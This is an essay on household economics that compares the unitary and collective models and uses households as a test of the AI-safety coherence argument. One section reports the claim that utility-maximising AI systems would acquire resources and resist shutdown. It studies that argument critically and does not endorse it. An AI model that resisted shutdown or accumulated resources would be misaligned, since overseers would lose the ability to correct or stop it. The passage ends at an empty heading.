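# Households as efficient groups without a single utility function, and what they imply for coherent AI

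## Two ways to model a household, and why they matter for theories of agency

Household economics studies how people who live together divide their money, time and work. For decades its standard approach was the unitary model, which treats the household as one person with a single utility function and works out what that person would buy. A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes such that the chooser always picks the highest-ranked one available. The main rival, the collective model, gives each member a utility function and assumes only that the household is efficient, meaning that no member could be made better off without making another worse off. Economists needed to choose between the two models to guide tax and welfare policy. The choice also bears on theories of agency, because a household is several agents acting, more or less, as one.

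A change in British family policy shows how the two models differ. Until the late 1970s, the state supported children partly through a tax allowance, which typically raised the father's take-home pay. Parliament passed the Child Benefit Act in 1975, the new benefit started in April 1977, and the tax allowance had gone by 1979 (Greener and Cracknell, 1998, *Child Benefit*). Child benefit was untaxed cash, and it usually went to the mother. In the Commons debate, the minister described the bill as moving tax relief "from her husband's pay packet to her purse" (Hansard, 1975). The sums were modest. The Conversation's *Wicks leak was a courageous act which saved child benefit* puts the old allowance at £1.94 a week in April 1977 for a standard-rate taxpayer with a child under 11, and the new benefit at £1.50 a week per child.

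Families then changed what they bought. *Out of the Wallet and into the Purse*, a study of household spending around the reform, estimates budget shares for a wide range of goods and finds shifts in those meant for an identifiable person, such as men's clothing, children's clothing and men's tobacco. The pattern suggests that children gained and men lost. If a family's total income and the prices of goods stay the same, it can afford exactly what it could before, so a chooser with one fixed ranking has no reason to buy anything else. Economists call this prediction income pooling, meaning that what a household buys depends on its total income and not on who receives it.

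### The family as one chooser

The unitary model is odd if taken literally, because it assigns tastes to a family rather than to the people in it. *Social Indifference Curves* (Samuelson, 1956) proves that a community of consumers has no indifference contours of its own (no shared ranking of bundles of goods), and then takes up the family as a special problem. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2011), in *Family Economics*, explain Samuelson's solution, which is to give the family a welfare function, a fixed formula that combines its members' utilities into one number. If the family keeps redistributing income among its members to maximise that number, its total purchases obey the same laws as one person's. A rule such as "she gets 60 per cent and he gets 40" generally fails this condition, because the split that maximises a fixed welfare function usually changes with prices and income.

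Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Social Interactions*, explained how a household could have a single utility function without its members agreeing on one. Suppose one member, whom Becker calls the head, cares enough about the others to give them money. Say a husband earns £70 and his wife £30, and he gives her £20 because he likes the result best when each has £50 to spend. If £10 of income moves from him to her, he gives her £10 instead of £20, and each still spends £50. On this account, a father undoes a child benefit paid to his wife by cutting the housekeeping money. The family's utility function is the head's own, and the head needs no dictatorial power to impose it. In one of Becker's examples, the head reads in bed only if he values the reading more than he values his wife's sleep.

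Becker also argued that even a selfish member will act to raise the family's total income, because the head will share out the gain. He called this the "rotten kid" theorem. Chiappori and Mazzocco (2017), in *Static and Intertemporal Household Decisions*, report that Bergstrom gave the first formal proof in 1989, and that it needed stronger conditions than Becker had given. The proof requires that an extra pound add the same amount to every child's utility, however much each already has. If children choose how hard to work, and each cares only about their own leisure and spending, they will typically work too little, even though this leaves the parent less money to give them. Becker's simpler result about transfers holds only while the head is still giving. In the example above, a shift of more than £20 leaves the husband with no gift to withdraw, and beyond that point it matters who gets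 the money.

So the unitary model can be justified, but only in special cases. The family must somehow keep to a fixed welfare function, have a generous head with enough money, or have members whose tastes take a convenient form.

### From bargaining to the collective model

Around 1980, other economists dropped the single ranking. Manser and Brown (1980) and McElroy and Horney (1981) modelled husband and wife as two people with separate utility functions who bargain over what to do. They used John Nash's formula, which selects an agreement based on how much each side gains over its threat point, the position it falls back to if talks fail. Divorce is one natural threat point. Lundberg and Pollak (1993), in *Separate Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market*, proposed a milder one, in which the couple stay married but stop cooperating, and each keeps to the tasks that traditional gender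 roles assign. In their model, paying a benefit to the mother instead of the father can change how the couple divide things, though it need not. Their later review, *Bargaining and Distribution in Marriage* (1996), cites evidence that husbands' and wives' incomes have different effects on what families do.

Bargaining models require the analyst to pick a bargaining rule and a threat point, neither of which is visible in the data. In papers of 1988 and 1992, Chiappori kept only the assumption that the cooperative models share, Pareto efficiency. (Apps and Rees took a similar approach in 1988.) An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available alternative would make one member better off without making another worse off. The collective model assumes that the household has some stable way of reaching decisions and that the decisions are Pareto efficient. It leaves open whether the couple reach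 them by haggling, by custom or out of affection. Chiappori, Donni and Komunjer later showed that any efficient decision process is a case of Nash bargaining for a suitable choice of threat point, so, as Chiappori and Mazzocco point out, the bargaining formula adds no prediction of its own.

Efficiency is easiest to understand through an example of inefficiency. In one from Browning and colleagues, worked here with £60 a week for each partner, each can spend on themselves or on something both enjoy, such as heating. Each partner's satisfaction is their own private spending multiplied by the couple's total spending on heating. If each decides alone, taking the other's choice as given, each puts £20 into heating and keeps £40, for a score of 40 × 40 = 1,600. If each put in £30, both would score 30 × 60 = 1,800. They underspend on heating because neither counts the other's warmth as a benefit.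 Economists call a model in which members choose separately like this noncooperative, and its outcome is usually inefficient. The collective model assumes that the household avoids this inefficiency.

It does not make the partners agree, or treat each other fairly. Many outcomes are efficient, including some in which one person gets nearly everything, and the household has to land on one of them. Under standard conditions on the members' utilities, an efficient household behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum:

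μ × (her utility) + (1 − μ) × (his utility)

The number μ, between 0 and 1, is her Pareto weight. At 0 she has no say and at 1 she decides everything, so economists read it as a measure of power. Its level means little by itself because it depends on the scales chosen for the two utilities. Importantly, μ may change with prices, incomes or distribution factors, which are things that shift the members' power without changing their tastes or the household budget. Divorce law is one distribution factor, at least for couples who stay together. Chiappori and Mazzocco cite a House of Lords decision in 2000 that moved English divorces towards an equal division of assets. Another is the wife's share of a given total income, which is roughly what child benefit changed.

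Suppose a couple has £100 for clothes, and each partner's utility is the logarithm of what they spend on their own. The weighted sum of their utilities is largest when her share of the money equals her weight, μ. If μ is 0.4, the household buys £40 of women's clothing and £60 of men's. If the benefit is paid to her and μ rises to 0.6, it buys £60 of women's clothing and £40 of men's. Both outcomes are efficient, since neither partner could have had more without the other having less. But the household chose different baskets with the same prices and the same budget. No fixed ranking of the baskets produces both choices unless it ranks the two equally.

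The household in the collective model still maximises something. Browning and colleagues give it a "household utility function" that looks much like the unitary one, except that it includes the weight μ. Each time μ changes, the household maximises a different function. If μ is constant, the collective model reduces to the unitary model, which is therefore a special case of it. The same happens if custom gives one spouse all the power. Otherwise, Browning and colleagues find a constant weight hard to believe if there is a real decision process between the partners.

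The unitary model still influences policy work, although it has lost standing in theory. *Gender inequality in expenditure Great Britain 1978 to 2019*, an Institute for Fiscal Studies working paper (2025), notes that analysts still usually assume households share equally when they measure the welfare effects of policies aimed at individuals. If parents spend child benefit on their children, that assumption understates how much the children gain.

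### The coherence argument and the household as a test case

Since the late 2000s, writers on AI safety have made a coherence argument that resembles the unitary model. Its first premise is that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximised expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies. It follows that they will act as if they maximised expected utility. Those who use the argument often add that such maximisers will tend to acquire resources and resist shutdown. Writers disagree about whether any theorem supports the first premise.

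Households offer a natural test of a similar inference, from "wastes nothing" to "acts on one ranking". Their members are what the AI literature calls subagents, parts of a larger system that have preferences of their own. If a group of subagents can avoid waste without acting on one ranking, then the absence of waste is poor evidence for a single ranking, at least in composite agents. The test covers only the part of the claim about choices without risk, but it is still informative because an expected-utility maximiser must also rank outcomes that are certain. A chooser with no fixed ranking of shopping baskets therefore can't be an expected-utility maximiser over those baskets.

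Households suit this subject better than most groups because they last and their members know a good deal about each other's wants and actions. Chiappori and Mazzocco base the case for efficiency on these facts. Partners can spot a change that would help them both, and they can hold each other to a deal through trust, social norms or the prospect of later retaliation. Couples should therefore be among the groups most likely to avoid waste. Browning and colleagues note that efficiency can still fail when norms reserve certain work for one sex, or when decisions such as moving to another city come up too rarely for the threat of retaliation to enforce a deal. Households are also practical to study because statistical agencies have collected detailed records of their purchases for decades, so economists can check the models against what families bought.

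Readers moving between the economics and the AI argument can easily confuse efficiency, safety from exploitation, and having one fixed utility function. To judge whether a choice is efficient, we compare it with the alternatives available at the time, using the members' own preferences as the standard. Safety from exploitation concerns a series of choices. An agent is exploitable if someone can run a money pump on it, meaning a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that leaves it with less than it started with. An agent has one fixed utility function if the same ranking accounts for all its choices, whatever the prices and whoever brought in the money.

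The clothes-buying couple is efficient but has no fixed utility function, and it may or may not be safe from a series of trades that leaves it worse off. If power swung back and forth between the partners, they might pay a fee to swap her coat for his and another to swap it back, though a couple that saw this coming could refuse the first trade. A household that followed a rigid ancestral rule could have a fixed ranking and still be inefficient, because the rule might ignore what its current members want. Two partners who each veto any trade that would make them worse off can't be traded into a loss, even though together they have no ranking of the many options on which they disagree. Evidence that a household is efficient, has a fixed ranking, or is safe from such losses is therefore not by itself evidence that it has either of the other two properties.

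The household evidence is also limited because the collective model assumes that each member has a stable utility function. It does not test that assumption separately, so a failed test of the model could reflect inconsistent individuals as easily as wasteful couples. Comparing the collective and unitary models can show whether people who are each assumed to maximise utility behave together like a single utility maximiser, but it doesn't test whether a single person or AI system has a utility function in the first place.

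## What each model predicts about household purchases

Surveys usually record what a household buys, but not which member gets the goods. To test the unitary and collective models, economists therefore need predictions about totals, such as how much food or fuel a household buys at given prices and on a given budget. In the collective model, those totals come from the weighted sum of the partners' utilities. Written out in full, the household's problem is to

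maximise μ(p, x, z)·uA + (1 − μ(p, x, z))·uB without spending more than x

where p stands for the prices, x for the budget and z for any distribution factors. Each partner's utility may depend on anything the household consumes, so the formula has room for shared heating, for affection and for dislike of the other's smoking. Prices and the budget may shift μ as well as limit what the couple can afford. Whatever shifts power does so through this single number, and economists derive most of their tests from that fact.

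Suppose partner A values only food and partner B values only clothing. Each good costs £1 a unit and the household's budget is £100. If A's share of the budget is £50, the household buys 50 units of food and 50 of clothing. If A's share rises to £70, it buys 70 units of food and 30 of clothing. Both outcomes are efficient. But if A's share rose because the state began paying a benefit to A instead of B, income pooling fails, because the household's purchases changed while its total income did not.

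The split of the £100 is the household's sharing rule, the division of the budget among members that would produce the observed choice. In *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors*, Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori (2006) explain that an efficient household has such a rule if all goods are private and each partner cares about the other's consumption only through the other's welfare. The household then buys what it would buy if the partners divided the money and each spent their own part, whether or not they actually do so. Chiappori and Mazzocco describe a variant for couples who share goods such as heating, in which the couple chooses the shared goods together and then divides the remaining money.

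### When a couple buys as one person would

A household with a constant μ, including one with a permanent dictator, is unitary. A household also buys as one person would if shifts in power don't change its total purchases. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, give the example of two partners with the same utility function.

Partners have the same preferences in this sense only if they agree about the household's outcomes, including who gets what. Two selfish people with identical tastes do not agree about who gets what. Suppose each spends the first £40 they get on food and the rest on clothing. If they split £100 equally, the household buys £80 of food and £20 of clothing. If A gets £80 and B gets £20, it buys £60 of food and £40 of clothing.

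Power also has no effect on the household's totals when utility is transferable, meaning that the partners can pass it between them at a constant rate, like cash. Suppose each partner's utility is their own spending money plus a benefit from heating, which is 8√h for A and 4√h for B when the household spends £h on heating. The couple do best to choose the h that maximizes the sum of their utilities, because whoever gains from a larger sum can compensate the other in cash. With a budget of £100, they spend £36 on heating and keep £64 as spending money. Power affects only how they split the £64, of which a powerful A might take £50 and a weak A only £20. Chiappori and Mazzocco point out that the Pareto weights don't measure power in this case. On the scale that makes utility transferable, both weights are always one half.

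Becker's rotten kid theorem, in which a generous parent's gifts lead selfish children to act in the family's interest, depends on a similar condition. Bergstrom (1989), in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, showed by examples that the theorem fails without transferable utility. A later account, Bergstrom (2005), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, gives the form that child i's utility must take:

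A(a)·xi + Bi(a)

Here xi is what the child spends and a is the list of everyone's actions, such as how hard each person works. The multiplier A(a) must be the same for every child. The children's utilities then add up to A(a) times the money the family has to spend, plus the Bi terms. Because a pound adds the same utility whichever child receives it, the parent can redistribute this total freely. If the parent wants every child to share in any gain, each child does best by making the total as large as possible.

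Without this condition, a child may gain by changing the terms on which the parent can help. In Bergstrom's example, a child gets more enjoyment from spending when it has more free time, so by taking extra leisure it benefits more from the parent's gifts and gives the parent more reason to give. Bergstrom also cites failures in models where people choose between spending now and later, and where families face all-or-nothing decisions such as whether to move or have a child.

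An efficient group can also behave as one agent when it divides a single good whose total amount is uncertain. Chiappori and Mazzocco describe a 2007 result of Mazzocco's that this happens if the members' attitudes to risk match in a particular way. For instance, if both partners have logarithmic utility, the household's weighted sum is the logarithm of the total plus a number that depends only on μ. A shift in power changes that number but not which gamble the household prefers.

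Some households look unitary only because the data are limited. Bourguignon and colleagues consider a household in which μ depends only on total income. Suppose A gets £50 out of £100, but £120 out of £200. The couple in the food and clothing example would then buy 50 units of each good on the smaller budget, and 120 of food and 80 of clothing on the larger. A single person who treats food as a luxury would buy the same baskets. If prices never vary, economists can't distinguish the couple from the single person, so with a survey from a single time and place they need distribution factors to test the unitary model.

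An inefficient household can also pass the income-pooling test. In the earlier heating example, partners who decided separately each put £20 into heating and kept £40. If £10 of income moves from him to her, she puts in £30 and he puts in £10, each still keeps £40, and the household buys exactly what it bought before. Chiappori and Mazzocco trace this result to Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), who showed that it holds as long as both partners pay towards the same shared good.

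### The price test

Price changes provide a test that separates these models better. When the price of coffee rises, a household reacts partly because coffee has become dear compared with other goods and partly because it has become poorer. Economists isolate the first reaction by working out what the household would buy if someone gave it just enough money to make up for its loss. The Slutsky matrix is the table of these compensated responses. Its entry for good i and price j is

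s(i, j) = (change in purchases of i per unit rise in price j) + (purchases of j) × (change in purchases of i per extra pound of budget)

The second term is the compensation. If a household buys ten jars of coffee and the price of a jar rises by a penny, the household needs ten pence more to buy the same goods as before.

For a chooser with one utility function, this table is symmetric. If a compensated one-penny rise in the price of coffee leads the household to buy two more packets of tea a year, then a compensated one-penny rise in the price of tea leads it to buy two more jars of coffee. The symmetry comes from the smallest sum of money that would keep the chooser at a given level of utility. When the price of tea rises slightly, that sum rises by the price increase times the amount of tea the chooser buys, so compensated purchases of tea are the sum's derivative with respect to the price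 of tea. The effect of the coffee price on those purchases is therefore a second derivative of the sum with respect to the two prices, and for a smooth function the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The table must also satisfy a sign condition: after compensation, the chooser does not on balance buy more of the goods that have become more expensive.

Now take an efficient couple and imagine holding μ fixed while prices change. The household would then be maximising one fixed function, so its table of responses, which Browning and colleagues call Σ, would be symmetric. Nobody can observe Σ, because a change in prices may also change μ. What economists can estimate is the table S, in which power has been free to move:

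s(i, j) = σ(i, j) + a(i) × b(j)

The number a(i) is the change in purchases of good i when A gains one unit of power. The number b(j) is the change in A's power when the price of good j rises and the household receives compensation. Suppose a unit of power for A means two more units of food, one fewer of clothing and one fewer of fuel. Suppose also that a higher food price raises A's power by one unit, a higher fuel price lowers it by one, and a higher clothing price doesn't change it. If each good costs £1, the extra responses are as follows.

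| Extra purchases of | when food gets dearer | when clothing gets dearer | when fuel gets dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Clothing | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Fuel | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Every column is the same list of changes (+2, −1, −1) multiplied by 1, 0 or −1, so the table has rank one. The rank of a table is the smallest number of columns from which one can build all the others by scaling and adding. The rank of this extra table stays at one or below however many goods the household buys. Browning and colleagues explain that this is because, at given prices and on a given budget, the efficient outcomes for two people lie along a curve, the Pareto frontier, and a shift in power can only move the household one way or the other along it.

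The unitary model predicts that the table S is symmetric, and the collective model for couples predicts that S is a symmetric table Σ plus a table of rank at most one. To check the second prediction without knowing Σ, economists swap the rows and columns of S and subtract the result from S. The symmetric part cancels, leaving a table with entries a(i)·b(j) − a(j)·b(i). Its rank is at most two because it combines only two lists of numbers, a and b. For a unitary household, every entry is zero.

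The rank part of this test needs at least five goods. In the remainder, each entry is the negative of its mirror image, and such a table always has an even rank. The rank must also be smaller than the number of goods. If all prices and the budget double, the household can afford just what it could before and buys the same things, so its responses to the different prices can't all be independent. An even number smaller than three or four is at most two, so with three or four goods any set of purchases would pass. With five goods the rank could be four, so a limit of two can rule out some sets of purchases.

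The rank condition captures nearly everything that efficiency implies about how a couple responds to prices. In *Characterizing Group Behavior*, Chiappori and Ekeland (2005) proved a converse that holds near any given set of prices. If a smooth pattern of purchases uses up the budget, does not change when all prices and the budget rise in proportion, and meets the rank and sign conditions, then one can construct two people and an efficient way of deciding that would produce it. They did not extend the result to all prices at once, and they suspected that it would not hold in that case. They also showed that price responses alone cannot reveal whether the members share their goods or consume them separately.

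The test can distinguish an efficient couple from one whose members decide separately. According to Chiappori and Mazzocco, Lechene and Preston (2011) showed that a noncooperative couple's Slutsky matrix is also the sum of a symmetric matrix and a second matrix, but the second matrix has a rank greater than one.

### Distribution factors and proportional effects

Economists often lack good data on price changes. They can still test the collective model if they observe at least two distribution factors, such as the wife's share of income and the state of divorce law. In the unitary model neither affects purchases. In the collective model each does so only by changing μ, so its effect on purchases of a good is

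(effect of the factor on μ) × (effect of μ on purchases of the good)

If we divide one factor's effect on a good by another factor's effect on the same good, the second term cancels, so the ratio is the same for every good. Suppose a rise in the wife's share of income adds £6 to spending on women's clothing and cuts spending on men's clothing by £4 and on alcohol by £2. If a change in divorce law adds £3 to women's clothing, it must then cut men's clothing by £2 and alcohol by £1. If it raised spending on alcohol instead, no efficient couple with stable tastes could make both sets of changes.

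Bourguignon and colleagues proved that this proportionality is the only restriction the collective model places on purchases when prices do not vary and the economist assumes nothing further about tastes. If purchases satisfy it, some pair of utility functions and some rule for dividing power will account for them. With only one distribution factor, there is no ratio to compare, so every pattern fits unless the economist adds assumptions, such as that some goods are private. Assumptions about bargaining can also make the test stricter. If one factor strengthens A and another strengthens B, a purchase that rises with one must not rise with the other.

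Bourguignon and colleagues expect a second test of proportionality to be more reliable in practice. Since the distribution factors affect purchases only through μ, and μ affects spending on women's clothing, the amount spent on women's clothing captures all the information the factors carry about power. Once an economist accounts for the budget, that amount, and how one of the factors affects it, the remaining factors should not help predict spending on anything else. This test is simpler because it checks each equation separately instead of comparing many equations.

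Browning and colleagues link distribution factors to the price test. Every column in the table of extra price responses is a multiple of the changes in purchases that follow when A gains power. A distribution factor, such as divorce law, changes purchases in the same proportions. So if we know how the household reacts to a change in divorce law, we also know, up to scale, how its reactions to prices must depart from symmetry.

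Proportional purchases don't prove that a household is efficient, although a failure of proportionality counts against the collective model. Chiappori and Mazzocco cite work by Chiappori and Naidoo (2015) on couples who divide their income and then decide separately how much to put towards shared goods. These couples are generally inefficient, but their purchases are also proportional if the partners pay for different shared goods.

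### Tests that assume no formula for tastes

To estimate a Slutsky matrix, an economist has to choose a mathematical form for demand. A household may then fail the test only because that form is wrong. *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2009) avoids this problem by working directly with prices and purchases from a survey of Russian households.

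The unitary model has a long-established test. If a household buys one basket when it could have afforded another, it reveals a preference for the basket it bought. These preferences can form chains. If the household chose basket 1 over basket 2, and at another time chose basket 2 over basket 3, then basket 1 ranks above basket 3. The generalised axiom of revealed preference requires that if a household's choices rank one basket above another, it never buys the lower-ranked basket when the higher-ranked one would have cost less. Afriat and Varian showed that a record of purchases fits some ordinary utility function if and only if it satisfies this axiom.

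If an efficient couple buys basket 1 when basket 2 was affordable, we learn only that at least one partner preferred basket 1, but not which one. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007), in *The Collective Model of Household Consumption*, worked out what such choices imply for a couple whose goods may be private, shared or a nuisance to the other partner. Their test checks each way of assigning the revealed preferences to the partners for contradictions. For example, if one partner must have preferred some cheaper basket to the one the couple bought, the other must have preferred the one they bought. The household fails the test if every assignment leads to a contradiction.

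An example of failure is a couple that faces three weeks in which one good costs £5 and the other two cost £1 each, and each week buys four units of the expensive good and one of each of the others.

| | Dear good | Food bought | Clothing bought | Fuel bought | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Food | 4 | 1 | 1 | £22 |
| Week 2 | Clothing | 1 | 4 | 1 | £22 |
| Week 3 | Fuel | 1 | 1 | 4 | £22 |

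Each partner has a favourite among the three weeks, so at least one week is nobody's favourite. Suppose it is week 1. At that week's prices, the week 2 and week 3 baskets would each have cost £10. For £20 the couple could have bought both, given each partner at least what they had in their favourite week, and had £2 left. The same calculation holds if it is week 2 or week 3. So the couple wasted money in some week, whatever their tastes and however power shifted between them, provided their tastes stayed the same and more of a good never makes either partner worse off.

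Such a contradiction requires at least three goods and three observations. With only two goods, we can always suppose that A consumes all of one and B all of the other. With only two observations, we can suppose that A decided everything the first time and B the second. The same kind of explanation works for a longer record if it divides into two parts, each consistent with a single ranking, because one partner could have decided everything in one part and the other partner everything in the rest. Cherchye and colleagues call this "situation-dependent dictatorship".

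This freedom makes a pass hard to interpret, because a household that chose irrationally might pass too. Cherchye and colleagues acknowledge in the 2009 paper that the general collective model may be so permissive that real purchases hardly ever contradict it. They therefore also estimate the power of their tests, which is how often a household that chose irrationally, for instance at random, would fail.

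### Counting decision makers

These results extend to larger households. A household with M decision makers has M − 1 independent Pareto weights, because only relative power matters. Prices can shift each weight, and each weight adds at most one to the rank of the deviation from symmetry. Chiappori and Ekeland point out that a household's consumption therefore reflects how many decision makers it has. For example, a household of three can show a deviation of rank two, which a couple cannot.

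Browning and colleagues apply the idea to children. If the parents decide everything and count the children's welfare as part of their own, the household has two decision makers and the deviation has a rank of at most one. If a child also has a say, the rank can be two. A rank of two would therefore refute the hypothesis that only the parents decide, but a rank of one would not show that the child has no say, because the test gives only a minimum number of decision makers. Two members whose power affects purchases in the same way count as one, and if the balance of power never responds to prices, a household of any size looks like a single person.

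Counting members this way also requires enough goods. With n goods, the rank of a Slutsky matrix is at most n − 1, and a group of n members can produce a deviation of that rank. Shifts in power could then account for all of the household's responses to prices, and Browning and colleagues note that the model no longer restricts those responses. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007), in the *Supplement to “The Collective Model of Household Consumption”*, reach the same limit without assuming smooth demand. They prove that data can contradict the model for M members if and only if there are at least M + 1 goods and at least M + 1 observations. In the three-week example, adding a grandmother to the household removes the contradiction, because each of the three adults could have decided one week's shopping.

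The model is already very weak just short of that limit. When the household has one fewer member than there are goods, the rank condition excludes nothing. The sign condition requires only that, for at least one change in relative prices, the household, once compensated, does not on balance buy more of what has become more expensive. In general, the rank condition can exclude something only if there are at least 2M + 1 goods for a household of M members, which means five for a couple and seven for a household of three. This would not matter if economists could use all of the thousands of different things people buy, but they usually group purchases into a few broad categories, which limits how many decision makers they could detect.

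Chiappori and Ekeland place households between two older results. One person's demand has a great deal of structure, but Debreu, Mantel and Sonnenschein showed in the 1970s that the total demand of a large enough crowd has almost none, even if every person in it is perfectly rational. A couple's demand has nearly as much structure as one person's, and each additional member reduces that structure.

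The same limit applies to any claim that a system is "made of subagents". If its proponents can add a subagent whenever a choice doesn't fit, the claim rules out nothing, because one subagent per observation can account for any behaviour. But a claim that exactly two subagents with fixed preferences share control efficiently rules out most of what the system might do, given many kinds of choice and many observations. The number of subagents therefore has to be small and set before anyone looks at the choices.

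A good fit does not show that the subagents exist. Chiappori and Ekeland's proof constructs members to match the purchases, and many different sets of members would match equally well. Household economists also have other evidence for the number of members. They know how many adults live in the home, and they can sometimes observe what happens when a new law or benefit gives one of them more influence. Someone who proposes subagents inside a single person or a machine needs similar evidence, such as a part that can be identified separately and a way to change its influence without changing the available options.

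## Evidence from household spending surveys

The unitary and collective models differ most clearly in how they predict purchases will respond to prices, so the most useful surveys are those in which prices vary. If a couple buys as one person would, its Slutsky matrix (the table of compensated price responses) should be symmetric, as a single person's should. *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (Browning and Chiappori, 1998) pooled several years of Canadian household budget surveys and tested for symmetry among 2,173 single women, 2,044 single men and 2,428 couples.

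Browning and Chiappori rejected symmetry for couples but not for singles. They report each result as a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as large a departure from symmetry if symmetry held. The p-values for the two groups of singles were 74.7 and 29.7 per cent, so chance can easily account for their departures. For couples the p-value was 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000. Browning and Chiappori then tested the collective model's weaker prediction, that subtracting some table of rank one or less would make the couples' responses symmetric, and did not reject it.

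The singles serve as a control group. A badly chosen formula for demand can produce asymmetry on its own, but it should then have done so among the singles too. Sample size doesn't explain the difference either, since the three groups are about equally large. People who marry may still differ from people who stay single in some way that the formula handles badly.

The effect of who earns the money is small. As the wife's share of the couple's income rises from 10 to 90 per cent, women's clothing goes from 6.2 to 7.8 per cent of the budget. That is an increase of a quarter, or $320 on a budget of $20,000.

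Browning and Chiappori add two caveats. The first is that the Schwarz criterion, a rule for choosing between models that penalises each extra parameter more heavily in larger samples, would favour the unitary model. With 2,428 couples, it requires each extra parameter to raise the usual measure of fit (twice the log-likelihood) by about 7.8, whereas a conventional 5 per cent test of one parameter requires only 3.8. The second is that the estimated elasticities, the percentage changes in purchases when a price or the budget changes by 1 per cent, are almost the same under both models. These couples therefore behave almost like single choosers, and someone who only wants to predict how a fuel tax would affect fuel sales can treat them that way with little loss of accuracy.

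### Whose income it is

Other studies use surveys to test income pooling directly, by checking whether a mother's money and a father's money have the same effects. *Intra-Household Resource Allocation* (Thomas 1990) uses Brazilian data on family health and nutrition to compare the effects of each parent's unearned income, such as rents and pensions. A mother's unearned income improved her family's health more than a father's did, and its estimated effect on children's chances of survival was almost twenty times as large.

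Thomas also considered whether bad data could explain the gap. If families pool their income but the survey records fathers' unearned income less accurately than mothers', fathers' income will seem to matter less, by the same proportion for every outcome. Thomas could not reject that pattern, so the very large ratio for child survival is weaker evidence against pooling than it looks. It is harder to explain through recording errors why mothers' income did more for daughters' nutrition and fathers' income did more for sons', because an error in recording a parent's income should affect sons and daughters alike.

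*Intra-Household Allocation of Consumption* (Bourguignon, Browning, Chiappori and colleagues, 1993) examined French couples' spending in nine categories, including men's and women's clothing, food at home, restaurant meals and health care. It used the husband's and the wife's labour incomes as distribution factors. These incomes affected what couples bought beyond their effect on total spending, which contradicts income pooling. The data did not reject the collective model's proportionality condition, which requires the ratio of the two factors' effects to be the same for every good.

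One objection to the French result is that earnings are partly a choice. A woman who takes on more paid work may need more clothes for it, or she may work more because she likes clothes and wants to buy them. Women with high earnings may also marry men whose tastes differ from other men's. In each case, spending on women's clothing would rise with the wife's share of income even if every household had one fixed ranking. Dauphin, Fortin and Lacroix (2017), in *Is consumption efficiency within households falsifiable?*, accept that the wife's share of income counts as a distribution factor only if people's working hours don't affect what they want to buy. They know of no test based on distribution factors that avoids this assumption.

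Economists have several partial remedies. Some restrict their samples to couples in which both partners work. Thomas's use of unearned income also helps, although unearned income depends partly on past work and saving. *Marriage Market, Divorce Legislation, and Household Labor Supply* (Chiappori, Fortin and Lacroix, 2002) used the ratio of men to women and the divorce laws where American couples lived, and found that husbands' and wives' working hours satisfied the proportionality condition. A couple doesn't choose its divorce law, but places with different laws may differ in other ways. Benefit reforms and randomised payments answer the objection better, because the change in income comes from outside the household.

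It is also often unclear which partner income belongs to. Chiappori and Naidoo point out in *The Engel Curves of Noncooperative Households* that couples own assets jointly, and that each partner's share depends partly on what they would get in a divorce. Dividing the rent from a jointly owned flat equally between husband and wife is therefore a guess.

The Canadian price result is less exposed to these problems. Symmetry is a prediction about how demand responds to prices, which no single couple sets, so the finding that couples violate it doesn't depend on treating earnings as random.

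### Russian couples, one at a time

Studies that combine thousands of households usually assume that similar people have similar tastes. Cherchye and colleagues avoided this assumption by testing each household in their Russian survey separately. They selected 108 people living alone and 148 couples living with nobody else, all employed and surveyed in eight years between 1994 and 2003. Each survey recorded a week's consumption, which they grouped into 21 categories, from bread and potatoes to services and rent. They used the revealed-preference test to check whether a single ranking could explain all eight of a household's baskets.

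All 108 singles passed. Of the 148 couples, 31 failed, which is 21 per cent. None of the couples contradicted the collective model.

The collective model assumes that each person has a stable utility function. No single person's spending in the sample contradicted this assumption, over a period that included the Russian financial crisis of 1998. Cherchye and colleagues therefore interpret the couples' failures as signs of shifting power between two people with stable tastes, rather than of changing tastes.

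These passes are stronger evidence if the tests are hard to pass. Cherchye and colleagues measured this by simulating couples who shop at random. For each real couple, they drew 1,000 sets of random baskets, keeping the couple's actual prices and total spending and skipping goods about as often as the couple did. These random shoppers failed the unitary test only 12.6 per cent of the time. If the test is about as strong for singles, around 14 of the 108 would have failed had they all bought at random. None did, which is evidence of orderly choice in the group, but most of them would have passed even with random choices.

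Surprisingly, the real couples failed the unitary test more often than those that shopped at random, so random shopping is evidently a poor model of a household without a fixed ranking. Two people with settled but different tastes who take turns getting their way may contradict a single ranking more often than a household that buys without any plan.

A couple passes the test of the general collective model if its purchases could have come from two partners taking turns as dictator. All 148 couples pass, but this tells us almost nothing about the model, because random purchases failed the test only 0.05 per cent of the time. In more than nine out of ten simulated samples, all 148 random couples passed.

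Cherchye and colleagues then made the model stricter by limiting how unequal the partners could be. In one version, each partner controls either 40 or 60 per cent of the budget in any given year. All the real couples still passed, while 96 per cent of the simulated samples included at least one random couple that failed. Cherchye and colleagues give this figure the most weight because they reject a model if even one household contradicts it. The result shows that the 148 couples were not all buying at random, but it provides little evidence about any particular couple, since a random couple fails this version only about 2 per cent of the time.

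Small shifts in power are enough to explain many of the failures. If the partners' shares are allowed to vary between 49.5 and 50.5 per cent, 12 of the 31 couples who failed the unitary test pass. Shifts this small could be real or could reflect errors in the data, such as using average regional prices instead of the prices each couple paid. The singles' data contain the same kind of error, but none of the singles failed.

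In the last version of the test, the shares may change only at the point where a couple's purchases begin to contradict a single ranking. All the real couples pass, while random couples fail about 10 per cent of the time even when dictatorship is allowed. But for the 117 couples who never contradicted a single ranking, this version is the same as the unitary test, which they had already passed. A couple with only one contradiction also passes automatically, because one partner could have been dictator before it and the other after it. The Russian data are therefore better evidence that some couples lack a single ranking than that couples are efficient.

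### A wasteful couple that passes

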